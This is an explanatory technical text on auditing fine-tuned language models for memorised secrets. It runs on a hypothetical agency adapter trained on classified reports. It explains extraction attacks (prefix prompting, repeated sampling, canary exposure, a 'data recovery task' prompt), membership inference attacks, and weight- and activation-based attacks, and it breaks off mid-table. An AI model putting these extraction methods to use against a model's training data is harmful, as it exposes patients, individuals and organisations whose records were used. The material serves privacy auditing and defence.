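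### Text, facts, patterns and skills

The five claims also do not specify what counts as "content". A model can retain the exact text of a report, which testers look for most often because a computer can check for it by comparing strings. It can also retain a fact and express it in words that no report contains.

A model can also retain a pattern that runs across many reports. Suppose the tuned model, asked to invent a convoy order, nearly always starts the convoy from one of two northern ports. A reader could infer where the agency has been active, although no report states it and each order was routine. Researchers call this *property inference*, and *SoK* contains proofs that it is separate from the attacks on individual records. Differential privacy resists all of those attacks when its bound is tight, but it doesn't rule out property inference, because limiting what one report can contribute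 doesn't hide what thousands of reports have in common.

Finally, a model can retain a skill that itself shows what the protected side can do, as in the earlier case of the militia's coded phrases.

Patterns and skills are difficult because they are also the reason for moving the model. The agency wants the contractors to have its report formats, its abbreviations and its way of planning a supply run, all of which are patterns across thousands of records. No mathematical definition can separate the patterns the agency wants to share from those it doesn't, so someone has to decide which ones the receiving side may have.

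### Comparing models trained with and without a record

To find out what a model owes to one record, the direct method is to train it again without that record. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a measure. For a text x,

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

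Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly given the tokens before them. A score of 0.6 means training on x raised accuracy by 60 percentage points.

Retraining once per document is impractical for a large collection, so Zhang and colleagues used the same set of models to score every document in a collection. For each of three collections of about two million documents, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

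Unusual texts scored highest. A news item printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a soup recipe 0.58. A report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two stock-market notices that a website had generated from a template scored about 0.04, because models that hadn't seen one notice had seen many like it. Some very hard texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

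The score separates what a model learned from a particular text from what it would have learned without it, which a fall in loss does not. The depot's report could score high, but each of the fifty reports of the radar fault would almost certainly score close to zero. If the agency trained each model on a random quarter of its reports, a model trained without one of the fifty would on average have been trained on about twelve of the others. The chance of missing all forty-nine is 0.75⁴⁹, less than one in a million. The "without" models would therefore have learned the fault nearly as well as the "with" models.

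The agency could fix this for a secret it knows about by training one set of adapters with all fifty reports and another set without any of them, which takes far less compute than training whole models. The comparison would still measure an average over training runs. The adapter the agency wants to ship came from one run and may have retained more than the average.

### How much an adapter can hold

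Morris and colleagues provide a way to estimate whether an adapter is too small to hold many secrets. They count how many fewer bits a model needs to encode a text than a reference model does. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a more probable text takes fewer bits to encode. With the base model as the reference, a model that raises the probability of "Karsholt" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5 saves log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. Picking one village out of 10,000 equally likely ones takes 13.3 bits, so that model has most of the secret.

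To measure capacity, the researchers trained small models on noise. Each text was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Noise has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can save bits only by memorising. As they added texts, the total bits saved rose and then levelled off. The plateau grew in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

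At 3.6 bits per parameter, an adapter with 40 million parameters can store 144 million bits, or 18 megabytes. Divided equally among 75,000 reports, that is 1,920 bits per report. If the base model's loss on the reports averages 2 nats per token, each token takes about 2.9 bits, so the adapter could store about 665 tokens per report, roughly a page. If the reports are ten pages long, it could store at most about a tenth of them word for word, or more than ten million secrets the size of the depot's location.

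The figure may not apply to adapters. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, trained from scratch for a million steps. An adapter changes a large frozen model through pairs of thin tables, and its training is usually much shorter. It might therefore store less per parameter, or more if it can use what the base model already contains. The figure also depends on the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which models memorised random labels and stored about 0.78 bits per parameter, and Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2.

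The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter isn't strictly a ceiling either. Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. The only firm limit is the size of the file, which is 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The exact capacity matters little for the depot, because even at 0.78 bits per parameter, each report's equal share is over 400 bits, thirty times what the location needs. Models also don't divide their capacity equally, as the scores for capitals and templates suggest. A capacity argument can show that an adapter doesn't contain the whole archive, but it can't show that a particular fact is missing.

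### A secret that is also public

Suppose a local newspaper printed that the army keeps fuel at Karsholt. The public base model may already name the village when asked, so the same answer from the tuned model doesn't show that it retains anything from the secret report. If the base model gave Karsholt a probability of 1 in 4 and the tuned model gives it 1 in 3, tuning has added about 0.4 bits.

The comparison can mislead in both directions. If the newspaper printed its story after the base model's training ended, the base model won't contain it, and the tuned model will seem to reveal something that any reader could look up. But the tuned model can also confirm a rumour. If the base model gives Karsholt a probability of 1 in 20 and the tuned model gives it 9 in 10, an adversary who has both models has good reason to believe the newspaper. Under Executive Order 13526, unauthorized disclosure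 doesn't automatically declassify information, so the agency would have to protect the confirmation as well.

*Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) tries to build this allowance for common knowledge into an audit. Every training text pushes the model's weights in some direction, and a text scores high when its push is unlike those of other texts. The scores give an upper limit on how much the finished model can reveal about whether the text was in the training data, regardless of the attack used. A sentence giving the date of the Battle of Waterloo should score low, because a model could learn the date from many other texts.

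This audit works less well for secret reports. It compares each text with the rest of the training data, so it treats anything common in that data as common knowledge. A codename that appears in all 75,000 reports would look as ordinary as Waterloo, although nobody outside the agency has heard it. The agency needs to compare what the model retains with what people on the receiving side can already find out, which requires a search of public sources as well as a calculation.

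### A secret the model can infer

A model can also produce a text that its training data did not contain. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish correctly from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages.

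The researchers' explanation was that near-copies had survived the deletion, perhaps with a different comma, and that some passages were easy to continue, such as a count in Roman numerals. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1%, and most of what remained was simple patterns. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment on another model, where many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

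Liu and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They took a social-media post too recent for the models to have seen, made as many as 2,000 copies, and randomly replaced about half the tokens in each copy. A search for long matching phrases would find nothing, and a person reading one copy would see mostly gibberish. After fine-tuning on the copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word.

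An agency that deletes every report containing the sentence about Karsholt may therefore leave enough in the remaining reports for the model to reconstruct the sentence. In that case the model has retained the secret, because the information came from sensitive reports. If the agency instead trains only on permitted paperwork and the model works out the depot's location from tanker bookings, the model has retained nothing from the secret report. It would pass a perfect retention test, but a contractor who asks it would still learn where the fuel is. A classification officer also has to consider what the model's answers reveal, not only where the information came from.

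Liu and colleagues found no case where a model had worked out a deleted passage by anything more creative than copying neighbours or continuing a pattern. But their largest retrained model had 2.8 billion parameters, and models now in use reason far better, so the result is poor evidence that a current model couldn't infer a depot from its deliveries.

### A patient with a rare diagnosis

In hospital data, a few attributes may be enough to identify somebody. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on a public set of de-identified hospital records. Given the start of a patient's history as a list of medical codes, the model generates a continuation. The researchers removed the codes for infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental illness from the prompt, then checked whether the model's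 output would still reveal those conditions.

The model did little better than chance when given only basic details such as age, but when given the first 50 codes of a record, it ranked a patient with a sensitive condition above one without it 72% to 75% of the time. It confidently predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients and was right for 72% of them, though it missed nearly nine in ten of the patients who had one.

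A model can make a correct prediction about a patient without having memorised that patient's data. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had come to the emergency department and soon gone home. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations, without any obvious medical reason. To separate memorisation from inference, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed only the patient's age in the prompt. The model is probably using a general pattern if it still makes the prediction at nearby ages, and has probably memorised the individual if the prediction becomes much less frequent. In the two examples they show in detail, the predictions held at similar ages.

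This check works worst for patients whose diagnosis or procedure appears only once in the training data, and they need it most. The researchers also prompted the model with such a diagnosis or procedure and the patient's age. Two diagnoses, a dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, produced worrying predictions, but both practically state the sensitive condition themselves, so the predictions prove little. A harder problem is that a model can't learn a general pattern from one case. Anything it associates with a diagnosis that only one patient has, beyond what medical textbooks and related cases would suggest, comes from that patient, so changing the age can't separate the patient from a general pattern.

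If the hospital can afford another training run, it can retrain without the patient's record to check where the prediction came from. If the prediction disappears, the first model retained it from the record, and a neighbour who knows the patient's age and unusual diagnosis could use that model to learn the rest of the record. If the prediction remains, the model inferred it from other patients or from general medical knowledge, and removing the record would not have protected anyone.

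## Extraction attacks and what their failure shows

To check whether a model resists attack, testers usually start with extraction. A success is easy to interpret. If the tuned model readily names Karsholt and the base model doesn't, the agency has a leak. A failure could mean that the model doesn't retain the secret, that the testers used the wrong prompts, or that they stopped too early.

### Prompting with the text before a secret

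In the most common attack, testers cut a training document just before the secret, give the model the text before the cut (the *prefix*) and check whether it continues with the original text (the *suffix*). Researchers often use 50 tokens for the prefix and 50 for the suffix. For the depot, the agency would enter the part of the report ending with "The reserve fuel is at" and check whether the model's next word is "Karsholt". Few contractors would have that text, so the test deliberately gives the attacker an advantage.

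The result also depends on how the model picks each token. Under *greedy decoding* it always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. This makes tests easy to repeat, but it can hide a leak. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia, a family of openly published models. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the original. Under *sampling*, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire suffix, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

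The same thing could happen with the depot. Suppose the tuned model gives Karsholt a probability of 1 in 5 and another village 1 in 4. A greedy test will never show Karsholt, however often the agency repeats it, but a contractor whose software uses sampling will see the name in about one answer out of five.

### Asking many times

Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts an attacker would need. If a model produces the secret with probability q in one sample, it fails to do so n times in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

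P(at least one hit in n samples) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 0.1%, ten samples include the secret about 1% of the time and a thousand samples about 63% of the time. A tester who stops at ten samples will almost certainly miss a secret that a contractor could extract in an afternoon with a simple script.

Testers who can see the model's probabilities can calculate q without drawing samples, by multiplying the probabilities of the secret's tokens from a single pass through the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies this method to books.

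Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but with enough samples the share rose to 9.04%. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also make the wrong model look safer. It extracted less from GPT-Neo 1.3B than from Pythia 1B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

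With enough attempts, a model might produce almost anything by luck, so the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. With 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3% of the unseen emails had a 90% chance of being reproduced, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Luck therefore explains few of the hits on passages of 50 tokens, but it could easily explain a hit on a village name. A base model that gives Karsholt a probability of 1 in 10,000 will produce it at least once in 63% of runs of 10,000 samples.

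Attackers also have to recognise the right answer. If one sample in a thousand names Karsholt and the rest name other villages, the attacker has no obvious reason to pick Karsholt. Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can often check a guess by other means, as with a credit card number. An attacker with satellite photographs could check a list of villages for fuel tanks, but would find it harder to check a claim about a radar.

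### Ranking a planted secret

An older method can detect a secret that the model never outputs. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted invented secrets, or *canaries*, in training data and measured how strongly the trained model preferred them to alternatives it had not seen. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
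2. Fill the blank at random and add the sentence to the training data, once or many times.
3. Train the model as usual.
4. Compute the probability that the model gives to the sentence with every possible filling, and sort the fillings from most to least probable. The planted filling's position is its rank.

The *exposure* of the canary is then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Nine digits allow a billion candidates, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 20 bits, and halfway down the list it is 1 bit. Because the testers chose the digits at random, a model that had not seen the canary would rank it near the top only by chance.

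Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in a small collection of financial news, and the trained model ranked it first among the billion possible nine-digit numbers. Greedy decoding would still have missed it, because the model's most probable first digit was 0 rather than 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same kind of ranking to detect slight memorisation in fine-tuned models whose generated answers show none.

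Google used the method to test Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish a sentence in an email. The researchers planted canaries up to 10,000 times each among a billion training sequences. Even the most repeated canary reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for them to extract it. According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), the exposure measure influenced later audits of commercial systems.

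The agency can rank a real secret the same way. With 10,000 place names as candidates, Karsholt's exposure can be at most 13.3 bits. But nobody chose Karsholt at random, so the agency should compare its rank under the tuned model with its rank under the base model.

### How often a secret has to appear

The depot is in one report and the radar fault in fifty, so the agency wants to know how much repetition matters. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured this in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, under conditions quite close to the agency's. They trained LoRA adapters of width 16 on 75,000 examples: news articles to classify, pairs of sentences to compare, and texts from which the model had to copy out personal details. They added 800 canaries to these examples, each an email address or phone number with the text before it. They planted 200 canaries once and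 the others 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times.

The four models had 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers trained each in three ways, with three runs of each:

- ordinary training;
- training with *gradient clipping*, which caps how far any single example can push the weights;
- training with clipping and added random noise, which provides differential privacy.

The simulated attacker could only query the model and knew the text before each secret. An extraction counted if the address or number appeared anywhere in the model's greedy answer. The table gives the percentage of canaries extracted, averaged over the three runs.

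| Model | Training | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | ordinary | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| | clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ordinary | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| | clipping | 0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| | clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
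| VaultGemma 1B | ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| | clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |

With noise added, the attack extracted nothing from any model, however often a canary was repeated. Repeating the attack with ten random samples per canary gave similar results in all three conditions, though the extraction rate for canaries that appeared only once rose from 0.8% to 2.2% in the ordinarily trained Gemma 2.

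Each column of the table covers different canaries, so the ones planted 50 times might have been easier to extract. Noor and colleagues ruled this out by planting the same 50 canaries at each of five repetition levels in Gemma 2. The attack extracted none of them when each appeared once, 36% at five appearances, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty.

Clipping delayed extraction in some models but didn't prevent it. When canaries appeared ten times, clipping cut the Llama model's extraction rate from 64.4% to 2.2%, but at fifty appearances the attack still extracted every canary. For Gemma 3, clipping increased the extraction rate at fifty appearances. Clipping barely affected accuracy on the models' normal tasks, and often improved it slightly, so the agency has little reason not to use it but can't treat it as evidence that a secret is safe.

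Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, and the attack extracted less from it than from the other models. But that protection covers only the pretraining data, and after ordinary fine-tuning the attack still extracted nearly half of the canaries that appeared fifty times.

The differences between models may come more from how the researchers trained them than from the models themselves. Noor and colleagues used the same main settings for every model in the table. In a broader audit, they gave each model the settings that suited its tasks best. The share of single-appearance canaries that the attack extracted then rose from zero to 29.8% for Gemma 3, from zero to 4.4% for VaultGemma, and from 0.8% to 7.4% for Gemma 2. The Gemma 3 result varied widely between runs. The agency therefore has to measure a safe number of appearances with its own model and settings rather than take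 one from the paper.

### Which secrets come out

Extraction attacks take time, so the agency might hope to run a faster statistical test first and attack only the secrets it flags. Noor and colleagues checked whether scores from such tests could be used to distinguish the extracted canaries from the others. They measured this with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen extracted canary scores higher than a randomly chosen unextracted one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and scores that separated the two groups perfectly would give 1.

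Across the models trained without noise, a recent membership inference score reached only 0.544, compared with 0.691 for the model's loss on the canary and 0.689 for exposure. None of the three scores would make a reliable shortlist. The researchers contrast the 0.544 with their broader audit, where the same membership score separated training canaries from unused ones with an AUROC above 0.96 for several models. That contrast is a little unfair because it compares different training runs. In the runs behind the 0.544, the score was also fairly poor at detecting membership, at 0.51 to 0.74.

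Repetition was a much better guide. The table's figures imply that ranking the canaries by how often they appeared would have given an AUROC of about 0.96 for the Llama model after ordinary training. But the agency could use this ranking only for the secrets it has listed.

### Names in hospital notes

Repetition is a weaker predictor of extraction in real documents. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The models learned to write follow-up plans from notes, and patients' and doctors' names appeared only in the notes. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers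 made each training step about ten times larger.

This is compatible with the results for canaries. Noor and colleagues repeated each canary in the same words and asked for it with the same prompt, so little else varied. A name in a hospital archive appears in many different contexts, some of which are much easier to prompt for than others. The fifty reports of the radar fault are probably more like the hospital notes in this respect.

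The hospital study also shows why testers need to run every attack on the base model. Given 50 tokens of a note, the fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters and its base model each completed one name correctly. When the researchers added the first letter of the name, the base model got 25 right. Five fine-tuned versions, trained from different random starting points, got between 29 and 91 right, and four of them got 36 or fewer. The fine-tuned versions each produced 12 to 15 different names, and the base model produced 15.

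The researchers then counted any name from the archive as a hit and told the model that it was taking part in a data recovery task. The number of hits on the fine-tuned model jumped from 1,604 to 46,186. Szep and colleagues conclude that the plain prefix attack seriously underestimates memorisation. But the same prompt got 45,637 hits from the base model, which had never been trained on the notes and was presumably guessing common German names. Fine-tuning added about 1%. A hospital that saw only the 46,186 would think it had a disaster, while the comparison shows that this prompt revealed very little about what fine-tuning had added. (A test can also include a control for lucky guesses by repeating each question after an unrelated prefix, as Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, does.)

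The tuned model still gave the real names in the notes much higher probabilities than the base model did, although part of that increase would probably also appear on notes it had never seen. A smaller adapter did not clearly help. An adapter with eight times as many weights produced the same total number of correct names, though these included 23 different names instead of 17.

### What an attacker gains from the weights

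An attacker with the weights can compute q exactly, even when q is one in a billion. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that compares the tuned model with its base and also uses the tuned model's greater confidence when generating its training data.

Other methods compare the internals of the two models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes one that doesn't require guessing the training data. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the base and tuned models and recorded the *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens, then added it to the tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. When asked for a joke about a barista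 and a physicist, one model trained on false facts about baking produced a heading for a cake recipe. An AI agent with these clues was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only send prompts.

That result comes from models trained on a single narrow topic, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect. An adapter trained on 75,000 varied reports might reveal less. But if the subject of the reports were itself secret, the agency would have a problem even if no sentence from them could be extracted.

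The weights can also help a competitor imitate a model. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculated how training on each text in a public collection would change the base model's weights, then chose texts whose combined effect would move those weights towards the tuned model's. They tested the method on a model that sorts news stories into four categories. A new model trained on 1,000 of the chosen texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the real data. The chosen texts were Wikipedia passages, so the method recovered the kind of data used but none of the actual records. A drug company might care about this more than the agency would. *WARP* (2026) uses similar comparisons to estimate the mixture of subjects in a model's training data.

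Finally, a holder of the weights can train the model further to bring out what it retains. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) gave a model the start of a passage and rewarded it for continuations that resembled either the true ending or one of several decoys. After this training, models reconstructed passages from their original training data more easily than other passages. The method improved on the next best way of detecting training data by 10.7% on average, which suggests that weights hold traces that ordinary queries don't reveal. The attacker must already have the suspected passage, so the method can confirm a leaked report but can't discover an unknown one. The researchers tested the method on whole passages, and it may not distinguish two versions of a sentence that differ only in the name of a village.

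### How much zero hits can rule out

Suppose the agency plants 200 canaries, attacks them all and extracts none. If the true extraction rate were r, the chance of getting no hits would be (1 − r)²⁰⁰. Testers usually rule out any rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely:

(1 − r)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack would extract less than about 1.5% of secrets like these. If the archive holds 20,000 such secrets, 1.5% is 300 secrets. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of canaries, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 canaries.

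Adding more trials doesn't always lower the limit. Noor and colleagues recorded no extractions in 9,600 attempts on models trained with noise, but those attempts used the same 800 canaries on twelve models. Only 200 of the canaries appeared once, as the depot did. For a secret that appears once, the limit in any one of those models is therefore still 1.5%, rather than the 0.03% that 9,600 attempts would suggest.

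The calculation also treats each secret as either extractable or not, but repeated sampling can extract a secret that a few samples miss. Suppose the agency draws ten samples for each of the 200 canaries and sees no secret. If every canary had a 0.1% chance of appearing in each sample, all 2,000 samples would still miss 13.5% of the time, so the agency couldn't rule out that rate. At that rate, a contractor who drew a thousand samples per secret would get 63% of them. The agency can avoid this problem by computing q directly, because it has the weights.

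These limits hold only for the attack that the testers used and for secrets that resemble the canaries. A computer can search for email addresses because they have a fixed form, but the same search would miss a paraphrased warning about the radar, however many canaries the testers used.

An attack's failure is most informative when the same attack has succeeded where it should. The zero extractions after training with noise are impressive because the same attack worked on two of the models trained without noise, extracting every canary that appeared fifty times in their training data. If the agency's attack extracts none of its canaries, including those it planted fifty times, the most likely explanation may be that the attack is bad.

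### Testing for the depot and the radar fault

The agency could train a second adapter with the same settings, adding 200 invented depots that appear in one report each and smaller groups that appear five, twenty and fifty times. This adapter would tell contractors about depots that don't exist, so the agency wouldn't want to ship it, and the result would apply only indirectly to the real adapter. If the attack extracted most of the invented depots that appear fifty times and none that appear once, the agency could say that the same attack would extract fewer than about 1.5% of its single-report secrets. This is the only test described here that covers secrets nobody has listed, and only if they resemble the invented depots.

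To check for Karsholt itself, the agency should test the adapter it plans to ship. If Karsholt ranks 4,000th of the 10,000 place names under the base model and first under the tuned one, the tuned model has retained the location, even if no prompt has produced it. If the rank moves only from 4,000th to 3,800th, that sentence reveals almost nothing, but the agency would still have to try other wordings, such as a question about where to send tankers in an emergency.

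The model is more likely to reveal the radar fault. After ordinary training under uniform settings, the attack extracted between 46% and 100% of the canaries that appeared fifty times. The agency's model has 8 billion parameters, and Hayes and colleagues extracted more from larger models. The comparison is inexact because the fault's wording varies, so testers should ask the kinds of maintenance questions contractors would ask and have someone read the answers. They should put the same questions to the base model, because heavy rain affects many radars and a general warning about it would not show that the tuned model had retained the fault. A warning about this particular radar that only the tuned model gives would be enough to stop the release.

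If all these tests fail to extract anything, the agency has a reasonable argument for letting contractors query the model a limited number of times. At q = 0.1%, a contractor with 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing the secret, though 50 contractors who pooled their attempts would almost certainly see it. The argument doesn't extend to handing over the weights, because anyone who held them could make unlimited attempts. The agency should repeat its tests whenever somebody publishes a better attack.

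## Membership inference and what it can settle

*Membership inference* can show that a report was in a model's training data even if no prompt makes the model repeat any of it. The tester must already have the report's text. The agency knows which reports it used, so it would run the test to find out whether an outsider could identify them. An officer might also run it on a model whose training records are incomplete, to check whether a particular report was used.

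### Two hypotheses about one report

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a game. A trainer trains a model on records drawn at random from some source and then flips a coin. On heads the trainer picks a record from the training set, and on tails a new one from the same source. An attacker who sees the record and can query the model has to choose between two hypotheses, that the training data included the record or that it did not.

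To choose, the attacker compares how well each hypothesis explains the model's loss on the record:

Λ = p(loss | trained with the record) / p(loss | trained without it)

The attacker guesses "included" if Λ is high enough. No other test based on the loss identifies more training records at the same false-alarm rate. To estimate the two probabilities, Carlini and colleagues train *shadow models*, some with the record and some without, and fit a bell curve to each group's losses on it. Suppose adapters trained with the depot's report have an average loss on it of 2.0, adapters trained without it average 2.3, and the standard deviation is 0.1 in both groups. A loss of 2.05 is about 20 times more likely if the agency used the report, while a loss of 2.15 is equally likely either way.

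Training shadow models takes a lot of compute, so many attacks on language models compute a simpler score and flag every record whose score passes a threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of training records that the attack flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of records not used in training that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

### Why average scores mislead

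Researchers often summarise an attack by its accuracy or AUROC, which both average over all records and can hide the exposure of a few. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of the people in a dataset with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but B is useless, while A would identify 75 reports with certainty in an archive of 75,000.

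The same thing happened with a real attack. The researchers trained an image classifier and guessed that the images with the lowest loss had been in its training set. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly identified every image as unused. An attacker looking for training images would learn almost nothing from it, although an officer who wanted to confirm that a report had *not* been in the training set might find it helpful for a few reports.

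Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. An attacker who acts on a positive result needs false alarms to be rare, and the attack's performance on records it can't classify with confidence doesn't matter much.

### Tokens the model gets wrong

A recent attack called EZ-MIA does much better than earlier ones by this measure. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, but only at the tokens that the tuned model gets wrong. The attack has five steps:

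1. Run the text through both models and record the logarithm of the probability that each gives to every token.
2. Keep only the tokens where the tuned model's most probable choice was not the actual token.
3. At each of these, subtract the base model's log-probability from the tuned model's.
4. Add up all the rises to get P, and the sizes of all the falls to get N.
5. Divide P by N, and flag the text if the result is above the threshold.

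Suppose the tuned model gets four tokens wrong in a passage, and tuning changed their log-probabilities by +0.9, +0.6, +0.3 and −0.2. Then P is 1.8, N is 0.2 and the score is 9. In an unused passage the changes might be +0.5, −0.4, +0.3 and −0.6, which gives a score of 0.8.

Wrong tokens are informative because each training step pushes up the probability of the correct token, and the push is proportional to how far that probability is from 1. If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.95, the push is small, and the token looks much the same whether or not the text was in the training set. If the probability is 0.1, the push is eighteen times larger. A text that wasn't used in training gets no direct push, so its token probabilities rise and fall only because of what the model learned from other texts. Dividing P by N also makes different texts comparable, since a text full of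 rare words tends to have large changes in both directions.

Ilić and colleagues tested EZ-MIA on 10,000 training passages and 10,000 unused ones, each 128 tokens long. On GPT-2, a small model, with all its weights fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, EZ-MIA caught 14.0% of the training passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the best earlier attack caught 1.8%. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, the average detection rates were 10.1% for EZ-MIA and 1.8% for the earlier attack. EZ-MIA needs one pass per text through each of the two models, while the earlier attack needs about 42 passes and a specially trained reference model.

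The attack's performance varies. On emails from the Enron collection, an 8-billion-parameter model with an adapter gave an AUROC of 0.886, but at a 1% false positive rate EZ-MIA caught only 3.3% of the training emails. The attack also weakens as the training set grows. For another model with an adapter, the AUROC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training texts to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. With the agency's 75,000 reports, the AUROC would probably be towards the middle of that range. False alarms were mostly short texts, which is a reason for caution about a positive result on a two-line message.

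### Votes from short windows

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model over short stretches of text. The method slides a window along the text and adds up each model's loss inside it. A window counts as evidence that the text was in the training data if the fine-tuned model's total is lower than the base model's. The score is the share of windows that meet this test, averaged over window widths from 2 to 40 tokens.

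Counting votes stops a few extreme tokens from deciding the result. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 machine-written lessons in the style of Khan Academy, an educational website. The average loss per token fell by 0.39 on the training lessons and by 0.33 on unused ones, so most of the fall came from learning the subject and style. The largest falls were nearly the same in both groups. The agency's abbreviations would have the same effect, so a simple average would mostly measure how well the model had learned them.

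Across eleven datasets, the window attack identified an average of 14.6% of training texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack. On the Khan Academy lessons, it identified 2.6% at a 0.1% false positive rate. These figures can't be compared directly with EZ-MIA's, because its researchers and the window attack's used different models, the window attack was tested on much longer texts, and neither team tested the other's attack.

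Chen and colleagues also found that the strongest signals were scattered almost at random through a text rather than bunched into passages. This fits the finding by Noor and colleagues that membership scores are a poor guide to which secrets an attacker can extract.

### What a positive or a negative is worth

Before running a test, an attacker has some idea of how likely it is that the report was in the training data. The easiest way to update this is to write it as odds, the chance that it was divided by the chance that it wasn't. The result multiplies the odds by the ratio of how often used and unused reports give that result. For EZ-MIA on the Wikipedia articles, the multipliers are

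positive: 14.0% / 0.1% = 140

negative: 86.0% / 99.9% ≈ 0.86

If the attacker starts with a 50% chance that a passage was in the training data, which is odds of 1, a positive result raises that chance to 99.3%. A negative result lowers it only to about 46%, because the attack misses 86% of real training passages.

The strength of a negative result depends heavily on how the engineers trained the model. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on news articles, once by changing every weight and once with a LoRA adapter of width 16. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

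| Model | Fine-tuning | True positives at 0.1% false positives | A positive multiplies the odds by | A negative moves 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | all weights | 33.1% | 331 | 40% |
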